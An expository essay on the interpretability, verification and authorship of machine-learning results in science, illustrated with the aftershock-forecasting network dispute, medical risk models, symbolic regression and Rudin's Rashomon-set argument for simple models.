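# Interpretability, verification and authorship of machine-learning results in science

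## What it means to inspect, verify and sign a machine-learning result

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can read a model and follow how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. It matters to science because researchers increasingly rely on models that nobody can follow. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register some 600 million collisions a second and software keeps about 100 of them. Physicists there have considered using a neural network to choose which collisions to keep. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that some of them, who wanted to be able to check and understand the sorting, called the change "a nightmare". Discarded data can't be recovered, so a fault in the sorting could remove the events that would have revealed it.

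People who rely on a machine-learning model may want to check its result, know why the result holds, or put their names to it. These aims may not all require the same view of the model's workings.

### Trained models and their scores

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Suppose a hospital has ten thousand scans of tumours, each with a label recording whether the tumour proved malignant. Researchers choose a family of functions, and a learning algorithm searches it for the function whose outputs come closest to the labels. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe this procedure for neural networks in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function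 to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels (the squared difference is a common choice), and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The trained network is a layout of neurons and a long list of numbers.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a flexible enough function can memorise them. Researchers therefore run a held-out test, in which they set some labelled cases aside before training and measure the finished model on those. If the model does badly, they change settings such as the number of neurons and train again.

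The usual measure of performance on yes-or-no questions is the AUC (from "area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two malignant tumours score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible malignant-benign pairs, the model ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk.

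Anyone can compute a model's test score without knowing how the model works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't capture, typically because the test poorly represents the task the model will be used for.

### Secrecy and complexity

An interpretable model is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as a short equation, a small decision tree or a set of curves. Builders restrict the model's form in advance, for instance by allowing only a few terms or by forcing the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain input rises. What counts as readable varies by field, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that no single definition could serve every field. With a black box, people can see the inputs and outputs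 but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Rudin says this may be because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret.

A model can be a black box because it is proprietary or because it is too complicated to follow, and the two problems call for different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because it is proprietary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS is not too complicated to follow. According to Rudin, the score ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls cases like this "shallow opacity", because someone who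 controls the system could supply the reasons and chooses not to.

A large neural network can remain opaque even when all its weights, perhaps billions of them, are open to inspection, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out. Creel describes a patient reader who, given the weights and a new image, could work out each neuron's response, layer by layer, and arrive at the network's classification. The reader would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network might show a different pattern of answers. An individual weight, such as 0.37 between two neurons, does not correspond to any concept a radiologist could name.

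Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the standard definition: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. A proof that skips a lemma is opaque to a student until the student works the lemma out. A simulation that performs a billion arithmetic steps is essentially opaque to everyone, because no person or team could go through them all.

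Humphreys left "relevant" fairly open, and conceded that one reader of a proof may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), specified that the relevant elements are the steps of the justification, and that opacity arises when a person lacks access to those steps and cannot survey them. This matches the two causes fairly well, since secrecy prevents access and complexity prevents surveying. Opacity is also always opacity to somebody, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses. A proprietary formula may be opaque to the defendant but clear to its programmer, while a large network is opaque even to its makers.

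### What there is to see inside

Lipton found that papers recommending interpretable models often meant different things by the word, and separated three senses of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that produces the output in a reasonable time. A decision tree with three questions easily qualifies. Size matters more here than the type of model. Lipton argues that a very deep tree, or a linear formula with a huge number of inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's scheme, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason. Creel objects that following one input to its output achieves little, because the input might trigger an error message at the first step, and tracing it would then reveal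 almost nothing about the rest of the program.

*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to make sense by itself, as when one branch of a tree holds all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A formula with ten thousand such parts could be decomposable but far too long to simulate. Lipton warns that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A person can therefore read the weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

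The remaining sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton says that deep learning offers no such guarantee. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) appears to disagree, and describes the training of a deep network as transparent because students in a first course often program the update rule themselves. Yet Stein and Raidl report that even designers with full access to the process may not understand how their network learns. Small differences in the starting weights or the data can change the course of training, and every update alters the conditions for the next. The disagreement is mostly about what "transparent" means, since a student can know every instruction in the update rule and have no idea what network it will produce.

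Creel's own scheme covers scientific software of every kind, and asks at which level a person's knowledge gives out:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program as a whole carries out. Climate models tend to lose it. Programmers join many sub-models with local patches that have no theoretical motive, and after enough patches nobody can be sure what the high-level algorithm is.
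- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries the algorithm out. Cosmologists had long used two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, unaware of coding errors in the way the software computed integrals.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with that machine and those data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, even when algorithm and code are both sound.

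One of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee another. With a deep network, a person may know the learning algorithm, read the code and trace a run, yet be unable to state the procedure the network has acquired. Creel thinks partial transparency is still worth having because it helps people find faults, and resists Humphreys' earlier advice to stop insisting on transparency where opacity is unavoidable. The cosmology case fits this view slightly awkwardly, because the errors were in the code but scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found them by running the same calculation through both packages and comparing the results.

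### Short equations and known mechanisms

Physical scientists often use "interpretable" in a narrower sense. Several of their methods search for a formula that fits the data, and they tend to call the result interpretable if the formula is short. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviews sixteen such works. All sixteen relied on sparsity, meaning a compact expression in familiar functions. Eight also took interpretability to mean that a reader can easily tell how the formula behaves across a range of inputs. Only two appealed to a physical mechanism, which Rowan and Doostan think is the criterion that matters.

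Their simplest example is a beam, fixed at one end, with a force *F* on the other. A program fitting measurements might return, for the displacement *u* of the free end,

*u* = λ₁*F* − λ₂*F*²

with both coefficients positive. Anyone can see that the formula must fail somewhere, since beyond *F* = λ₁/2λ₂ a harder push would bend the beam less. An engineer will also recognise ordinary elastic bending in the first term and stiffening at large deflections in the second. But the engineer brought that knowledge along. Let *F* be hours of study and *u* a test result relative to the average, and the same short equation no longer has an evident mechanism behind either term.

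The converse case is a formula for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material, with so many nested logarithms and exponentials that nobody could understand its behaviour by looking at it. Rowan and Doostan still count it as interpretable, because physicists know what the quantity is and where it belongs in the theory of materials. They would say the same of an ordinary neural network used in its place. They define a learned model as interpretable when scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it supplies an empirical part of a theory they have derived from such principles. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which researchers in this field often cite as their model, did not meet this definition in 1619. The laws were short and accurate, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton's mechanics explained them some seventy years later.

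Rowan and Doostan accept that a discovery of new basic principles is therefore not interpretable. They still see a use for short equations, because a theorist may one day derive one from first principles, as Newton did, but is very unlikely to derive a deep network that way.

The distinction seems right, but the vocabulary is confusing because under it a neural network is interpretable and Kepler's ellipses are not. It is clearer to call a model "interpretable" if a person can read it, and to use "understanding" for what Newton added. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Post-hoc explanations, which separate methods produce for trained models, are meant to explain how the model works.

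### Verifying, understanding and answering for a result

Verifying a claim means using methods the relevant community accepts to check that it is correct. Understanding it means being able to explain why it holds, defend it, and say when it would fail. Long before computers, Kepler could check his laws against the recorded positions of the planets without understanding them in this sense.

Scientists can sometimes verify a machine-learning result without inspecting the model. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio dishes, collects data so sparse that many different images of a black hole would fit them. Its analysts are also years behind, and an image published in 2025 uses observations from 2021. Machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque imaging algorithm without knowing how it works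 inside, provided they check its results with independent methods. Their main worry is the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Physicists do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail, and a learning algorithm that depends on them would have the same problem.

How much a person needs to see also depends on what the claim is about. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that a closed language model, which researchers can use only by sending and receiving text, is good enough for proposing solutions that somebody can then verify. It is poorly suited to claims about the model itself, because its owner may change it without notice. Scores on one test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions of GPT-3.5 and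 GPT-4 three months apart. A closed model is inadequate for claims about its internal mechanisms, and even published weights are only sometimes sufficient.

Scientists answer to other people for their results. Müller traces the worry about opacity to the ordinary practice of justifying decisions to one another. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a credit card wants reasons, and a causal history of the computation would not provide them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) starts from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many hold that people can be responsible only for what they control, and adapts two conditions of control to science. *Tracking* holds when a method responds to the standards that its field accepts. *Tracing* holds when at least one scientist can explain, in the field's terms, how the method reached its outcome.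 A biologist who copies DNA by the polymerase chain reaction can usually meet both conditions, since each step has a benchmark and a known purpose. A network that sorts scans by some non-medical mark in the image fails the tracking condition, even if it looks accurate. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, so a scientist who can trace only part of the work may still have some control.

A person who signs a paper takes credit for the finding and agrees to respond when a colleague finds a fault in it. An engineer who signs a bridge design accepts a similar responsibility to the people who will use the bridge. If signing a paper amounts to promising that competent people have checked the result, an opaque model may not be an obstacle. The promise is harder to keep if each contributor also needs authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend the specific claims in their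 own part of the work. Which of these tasks require a person to see inside the model: verifying a result, understanding it or answering for it?

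## What a person can check by reading an interpretable model

Seismologists have forecast aftershock locations about equally well with a deep network and a one-line formula, using the same data. Anyone with a calculator can work through the formula. Doing so reveals some possible faults but not others, and much the same is true of interpretable models in medicine and engineering.

### A network and a formula for aftershocks

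Aftershocks are earthquakes that follow a large one, the mainshock, in the same area. Seismologists have known since Omori's work in 1894 how their number falls over time, but forecasting where they will strike is harder. The best-known physical criterion for location is Coulomb stress. When a fault slips, it increases the stress on some of the surrounding rock and reduces it on the rest, and aftershocks should cluster where the stress has increased.

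DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, used a deep network to look for a better criterion. They divided the area around each of 199 mainshocks from around the world into cells, and labelled a cell 1 if it had an aftershock within a fixed period and 0 otherwise. The inputs for each cell were the absolute values of the mainshock's changes to the six independent components of stress, and the negatives of those values. The network had six layers of 50 neurons and 13,451 parameters, and it turned these twelve inputs into a score between 0 and 1. On mainshocks held out of training, the network had an AUC of 0.85. Coulomb stress had an AUC of 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

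Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced this result and then tried to get it with less. They used logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron whose fixed function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the weighted sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1. Given one input, the logarithm of the summed absolute stress changes, and two parameters, it also had an AUC of 0.85. They then dropped stress and used two simpler quantities. One was the distance *r* from the cell to the nearest part of the rupture. The other was the slip *d*, the average distance by which the two sides of the fault moved past each other. This version has three coefficients and an AUC of 0.86:

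Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*]))

with *r* and *d* both in metres.

### Working through the formula

If the fault slipped by 1 metre, log₁₀ *d* is 0 and the last term vanishes. For a cell 10 kilometres away, *r* is 10,000 and log₁₀ *r* is 4, so the square bracket is 10.18 − 9.28 = 0.90. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.90)), or about 0.71. At 100 kilometres, the bracket is 10.18 − 11.60 = −1.42 and the score is about 0.19. Anyone can repeat this for any cell and compare the answer with the output of the researchers' program.

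Some checks take only a minute or two:

- The signs should make physical sense. Distance has a negative coefficient and slip a positive one, so the score falls as cells get farther away and rises for bigger ruptures, as a seismologist would expect. A plus sign in front of 2.32 would point to a mistake.
- Extreme inputs should give sensible outputs. The score approaches 0 at great distances and 1 very close to the rupture, and it never leaves that range. At a distance of exactly zero the logarithm is undefined, so a program needs a special rule for cells that the rupture crosses. Very small earthquakes expose a weakness. For a slip of 1 millimetre, which happens in tremors far too small to feel, the formula still gives 0.89 at a distance of 100 metres. DeVries and colleagues chose large mainshocks, and the formula is no guide to tiny ones.
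- The units have to match. A user who enters 100 kilometres as 100 gets 0.996 instead of 0.19.

A less obvious property comes out of comparing the coefficients. Since 2.32 is twice 1.16, the two terms combine:

−2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d* = 1.16 log₁₀(*d*/*r*²)

The score therefore depends only on slip divided by the square of distance. A slip of 1 metre at 10 kilometres gives the same score, 0.71, as a slip of 4 metres at 20 kilometres. Mignan and Broccardo fitted the two coefficients separately, with margins of 0.02 and 0.01, so a ratio of exactly two may be partly luck. A seismologist could still test the claim by collecting cells with the same *d*/*r*² from large and small ruptures and counting how many in each group had aftershocks. Nobody could extract this claim by reading the network's 13,451 weights.

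A reader can also compare the formula with what the field already knows. This is easier after converting the score into odds, the probability of an aftershock divided by the probability of none. Quadrupling the slip doubles the odds. The odds fall from about 2.5 at 10 kilometres to about 0.24 at 100 kilometres, roughly a tenfold drop for a tenfold increase in distance. This fits the pattern seismologists already accepted, in which the density of aftershocks declines as a power of distance.

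In a later review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) write the formula as a power law with the coefficients as exponents. This is correct for natural logarithms, but the published coefficients are for base-10 logarithms and have to be divided by 2.303 first, which gives exponents of about 1.01 for distance and 0.50 for slip. Someone who used the distance coefficient, 2.32, as the exponent would expect the odds to drop about 200-fold between 10 and 100 kilometres, which the hand calculation above rules out.

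### Why 0.71 is not a 71% chance

Far fewer than 71 in 100 cells with a score of 0.71 have an aftershock, so the score can't be read as a probability. Mignan and Broccardo report that aftershocks had occurred in only 5.4% of the cells that either model scored at 0.5 or higher.

The gap comes from the training data. Cells with aftershocks are rare, but the researchers trained on a balanced set, in which cells with and without aftershocks were equally common. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for handling rare classes, the classifier then learns the base rate of the balanced set, so its probabilities for the rare class are too high. The review cites logistic regression experiments in which balancing the data led to strong overestimates and did not raise the AUC. It also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported whether predicted probabilities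 matched observed frequencies.

The correction is easy for anyone who knows the true base rate. The online statistics chapter *Rare Events* describes a method that King and Zeng (2001) proposed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. It adjusts the constant for the difference in base rate between the sample and the population, and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. If, for illustration, one cell in fifty has an aftershock, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, and the constant drops by the natural logarithm of 49, from 10.18 to about 6.29. The score at 10 kilometres falls from 0.71 to about 0.05. The ranking of the cells doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.86.

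A reader could not discover the need for this change from the printed formula, because a constant of 10.18 looks no more suspicious than 6.29. The reader has to know how the researchers chose their training cells, or compare the scores with real frequencies.

### The dispute over the network

In October 2019 *Nature*, which had published the network, also published a version of Mignan and Broccardo's criticism, with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the network's authors. Meade answered that the close match between the network and a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019).

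DeVries and colleagues compared their network with several simple measures of stress and found that these accounted for most of its performance. But as Mignan and Broccardo point out, Meade, DeVries and others had already ranked the same measures in 2017 without a neural network, with AUCs of about 0.85. The network's improvement from 0.58 to 0.85 was over a weak baseline, Coulomb stress. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, speculates that even Coulomb stress might score about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the mainshock relieves all the stress in the region. Weak comparisons were common in this literature. Of the 77 articles on neural networks and earthquakes in Mignan and Broccardo's review, only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

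A person can sometimes learn a good deal about a black box by reading the list of its inputs. This network's inputs help explain why such a simple formula could match it. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each stress change, and the six extra inputs with minus signs don't restore it. Mignan and Broccardo argue that the remaining information is mainly the distance from the rupture, scaled by the size of the slip. All the models therefore produce maps on which the score decreases with distance on every side of the fault.

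Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, had raised a different objection. In *aftershocks issues*, a public copy of the original code with his own tests, he showed that the network scored higher on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. He also got similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million, and identified a possible source of leakage, where training data includes information that would not be available in real use and so inflates test scores. DeVries and Meade rejected the criticism, and *Nature* declined to act on it.

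A person cannot settle this dispute by reading the formula, because the suspected fault is in how the researchers divided the data. The formula does provide some indirect evidence, because a model with three coefficients has almost no capacity to memorise individual earthquakes, yet it did as well as the network on the same test. Any advantage the network gained by memorising leaked data was therefore probably small.

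### Aftershock forecasting since then

Operational earthquake forecasts still rely heavily on statistical models with a few adjustable parameters. In the main research standard, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, every earthquake can trigger others, at a rate that declines with time and distance according to fixed formulas. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) compared five neural models with ETAS, and none did better. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) notes that purely neural models have still not consistently beaten ETAS, and tries building known seismological laws into the network.

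Another recent network, described in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026), has had more success. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trained to produce maps of coming earthquakes. Zhu tested it on 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025, giving it the earlier seismicity and the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. The network forecast the locations of later aftershocks more accurately than the US Geological Survey's operational model at every horizon from three hours to a month. After the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan, the aftershocks stretched about 150 kilometres along the fault. The network reproduced this elongated shape, while the operational model spread its forecast in a broad circle. In southern California, the network matched versions of ETAS that Zhu had tuned separately for two regions.

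The 2019 finding that a deep network added nothing to a simple formula held for one network with twelve inputs and does not carry over to every later one. Mignan and Broccardo's formula uses distance from the rupture, so it would also follow the shape of the fault at Noto, but someone has to supply the rupture's geometry. They considered such data available in near real time, but Zhu says a rupture model is rarely ready in the first hours, when a forecast matters most.

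### When experts read the model

The seismologists who checked the aftershock formula were specialists in modelling. Doctors and engineers who have never built a model can also find faults in one if its parts correspond to things they know.

In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced a list of plain rules, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions could have sent home the patients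 who most needed treatment.

A held-out test would not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same care and the rule predicted their survival well. Caruana thinks a neural network trained on the same records had probably picked up the same pattern, but it had no list of rules for a doctor to object to. The team chose logistic regression although the network was more accurate. The logistic regression model also gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk, but the team could change that weight by hand.

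Years later, researchers at Microsoft and Cornell returned to the data with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input so that a doctor can look at the effect of each. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the GAM was as accurate as the best of the old networks. The GAM showed the asthma effect again, along with others of the same kind. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists a history of chest pain and a history of heart disease among them, both of which appeared to lower the risk. Caruana also advises suspicion of sudden jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies. The curve for age looked wrong above 100, so he repaired it by forcing it to move in one direction only.

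Whether these patterns are errors depends on the model's use. Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. The records don't contain this information, and Caruana points out that collecting it would be unethical because it would mean withholding treatment from asthmatics. The doctors' correction therefore rests on medical knowledge alone. They know whether the weight should be positive or negative, but have no data to estimate its size.

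In New York, engineers found faults in the records. From 2007 Cynthia Rudin's team worked with Con Edison, the city's electricity company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. Solar Daily's *Ranking Of Manholes Prioritizes Repairs And Maintenance* (2009) puts the number of manholes in Manhattan at 51,000. The data included more than 61,000 "trouble tickets", mostly written by dispatchers, which needed extensive processing before they gave a fair picture of past events. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* says some of the project's records went back to the 1880s.

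Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a project with power engineers in which complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The team could show the logistic models to the engineers, whose comments helped the team find problems in the dataset and refine the question. Rudin credits this exchange with making the whole project more accurate. The gain came from better data, so comparing the two kinds of model on the original data would not have revealed it.

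Both cases come from researchers who advocate interpretable models, and neither had a comparison group, such as a second team of engineers who saw only the predictions. The cases show that experts can find serious faults by reading a model, but not how often they do so or how many faults they miss. For example, the old pneumonia rules had revealed the asthma problem, but the researchers still wondered what else was wrong.

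### Searching for an equation

Mignan and Broccardo chose the form of their equation and used a computer to fit three numbers. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. Rowan and Doostan describe the usual method as a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection. For example, let *a* be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and *T* the length of its year in Earth years. Mars has *a* = 1.52 and *T* = 1.88, and Jupiter has *a* = 5.20 and *T* = 11.86.

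1. The researcher supplies the data and a set of building blocks, such as *a*, constants, addition, multiplication and the square root.
2. The program combines these at random into a first population of formulas. It might include *T* = *a* and *T* = *a* × *a*.
3. The program scores every formula by its error on the data, usually with a penalty for length. For Jupiter, *T* = *a* gives a year of 5.2 and *T* = *a* × *a* gives 27, so both are poor.
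4. It keeps the better formulas and varies them, by changing one piece or by swapping pieces between two formulas. If it replaces one *a* in *a* × *a* with √*a*, the result is *T* = *a*√*a*, which is right for both planets.
5. It repeats the scoring and varying for many generations and adjusts any constants along the way. The researcher then chooses among the survivors, weighing accuracy against length.

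The selected formula here is Kepler's third law. A related method, SINDy, starts with a fixed library of possible terms and keeps as few as it needs to fit the data. Researchers use it mainly to find the differential equations that govern a changing system.

Reading is useful at the last step, because several formulas may fit about equally well. Suppose the program had data for only the Earth and Mars. The straight line *T* = 1.68*a* − 0.68 fits both, and no test on those two planets could separate it from Kepler's law. But a reader who tries small values of *a* will find that the line gives a negative year for any planet closer to the Sun than about 0.4 astronomical units. That rules it out as a general law without data from a third planet.

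Scientists have applied symbolic regression in climatology and materials science. Rowan and Doostan review results that include the formula for gravitational force, which researchers recovered from data on orbits. This demonstrates that the method can find a true law in observations, but the result was unusually easy to check because Newton had published the law in 1687. A reader can still check a new formula's signs, units and behavior at extreme values, but has no known law to compare it with.

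### Faults that remain in a readable model

Two readable models can fit the same data and suggest different causes. Rudin discusses a warning from the statistician Leo Breiman, who imagined two statisticians fitting different models to one dataset. Both models pass the standard tests but lead to different conclusions about how nature works. Rudin adds that analysts may pick the wrong variables and never find out. The aftershock formulas perform almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.85 for the version with stress and 0.86 for the version with distance and slip. A reader who saw only one of them might conclude that stress explains aftershocks or that it is irrelevant, depending on which one they saw.

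The slip *d* in Mignan and Broccardo's formula is an estimate from another model, so a reader who takes it for a direct measurement will trust the result too much. The slip values came from the same collection of rupture models that DeVries and colleagues used to calculate stress. Zhu explains that seismologists infer such a model from seismic recordings and ground movements, that more than one rupture can fit the same recordings, and that the answer depends on an assumed shape for the fault. This weakens Mignan and Broccardo's argument for using distance and slip instead of stress, which is that people can measure distance and slip but have to calculate stress from assumptions about the rock.

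The variable "asthma" in the pneumonia data had a similar problem. It named a disease but also carried information about how quickly and intensively doctors had treated the patient. Recognizing this required knowledge of the hospital's practice.

Outputs can mislead in the same way. A label of 0 means that the catalogue lists no aftershock in that cell, though one may have occurred. Zhu notes that the shaking from larger aftershocks hides many smaller ones in the hours after a mainshock, and that newer detection methods find up to ten times as many earthquakes as routine methods. If seismologists rebuilt the training set from a fuller catalogue, many zeros would become ones and the fitted coefficients would probably change. The new formula could still have the same signs and behave sensibly at the extremes, so a reader with only the two equations could not tell which catalogue each came from.

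## Whether transparent models predict less well

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that readable models generally predict less well than complicated ones. If he was right, anyone who wants to check a model by reading it has to give up some accuracy. The three-coefficient formula that matched a deep network at predicting aftershocks suggests that a readable model can be just as accurate, but one case isn't enough to establish how often this happens. The loss of accuracy depends on how predictable the outcome is and on which readable model the researcher tries.

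### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. One writes down a simple model of how nature produced the data, often a linear one, and the other uses any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman sided with the second, writing that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. The random forest, which he invented, combines the votes of many trees. It usually predicts better than a single tree but contains too many trees for a person to follow.

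Rudin had already disputed this conflict in her 2018 paper against black boxes, and in 2025 she answered Breiman directly. She says very sparse models do about as well as black boxes on most problems with tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records) and noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't fully determine it. For example, of two prisoners with identical records, one may reoffend and the other may not.

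She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he had the wrong simple models in mind. A linear model has to change the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a GAM can let the risk fall with age and then level off. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

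The evidence is better for the GAMs than for the trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared trees built by GOSDT, an optimising program, with ordinary trees built by choosing each split greedily, as CART does. The ordinary trees were slightly more accurate, but the optimised trees were much smaller and therefore easier to read.

Breiman heard a similar objection at the time from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. Hoadley wrote in a published comment that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

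### The Rashomon set

Breiman also noticed that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin uses the effect to argue against Breiman's dilemma. If a dataset has a great many good models, she argues, some are likely to be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this idea exact. Let *F* be the hypothesis space, which contains all the models under consideration, such as every decision tree of depth 4. Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the model with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

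*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

If the best tree misclassifies 20% of patients and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole space that the set takes up:

ratio = *V*(*R*(*F*, θ)) / *V*(*F*)

*V* stands for volume or, when the space is finite, usually the number of models. If 20,000 trees out of a million qualify, the ratio is 0.02. With a large enough θ, every model qualifies and the ratio is 1, so a ratio is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports θ.

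### From noise to simple models

Label noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 15%, and someone flips a random 20% of the labels. A model with error rate *e* will then appear to have error rate *e*(1 − 2ρ) + ρ, where ρ is the share of flipped labels. The two rates become 26% and 29%, which narrows the gap from five points to three. With 40% of labels flipped, the gap would be one point. More models therefore fall within any fixed margin θ of the best model's error rate.

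Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add the analyst's behaviour to the argument:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. A model with error rate *e* has variance *e*(1 − *e*), which rises from 0.09 to about 0.19 for the better model in the example.
2. With higher variance, the training score is a poorer guide to new data. The paper's upper bound on the gap between true and training error contains a term proportional to √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models and *n* is the number of cases.
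3. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in each round, and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. Allowing trees one more level adds bad trees faster than good ones. Over 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the class became more complex.

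The 2019 paper gives the last step of the argument, from a large Rashomon set to simple models inside it. Each model is a point, and two points are close together if their models give similar outputs. A ball of radius δ around a model contains every model that differs from it by at most δ. A large Rashomon set may have room for many non-overlapping balls. If each ball contains at least one simple model, the set has at least as many good simple models as it has balls.

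This requires two assumptions. The first is that simple models are spread through the space, so that every good complex model has a simple one within distance δ. Step functions can meet this condition because, with enough steps, they can approximate any smooth curve. Straight lines can't. If risk is high at both very low and very high blood pressure, no straight line comes near the right curve. When all the simple models lie in one region, the Rashomon set may lie outside it.

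The loss must also be smooth, meaning that a small change to the model changes the loss only slightly. Suppose that a move of distance δ changes the loss by at most δ, and δ is 0.01. Then the simple neighbour of the best model has a loss at most 0.01 higher, which puts it in the Rashomon set for θ = 0.01. If a small change could raise the loss sharply, the neighbour might predict far worse and the argument would fail.

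A numerical example from Semenova and colleagues shows why the size of the set of good models matters. Suppose the complex space has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A simpler class of 526 models, drawn at random from that space, will contain a good one with a probability above 99%. If only 0.1% are good, the simpler class needs 5,156 models to reach the same probability. Real classes of readable models are not drawn at random, and the paper uses random drawing only as a stand-in for a class that is spread evenly across the space.

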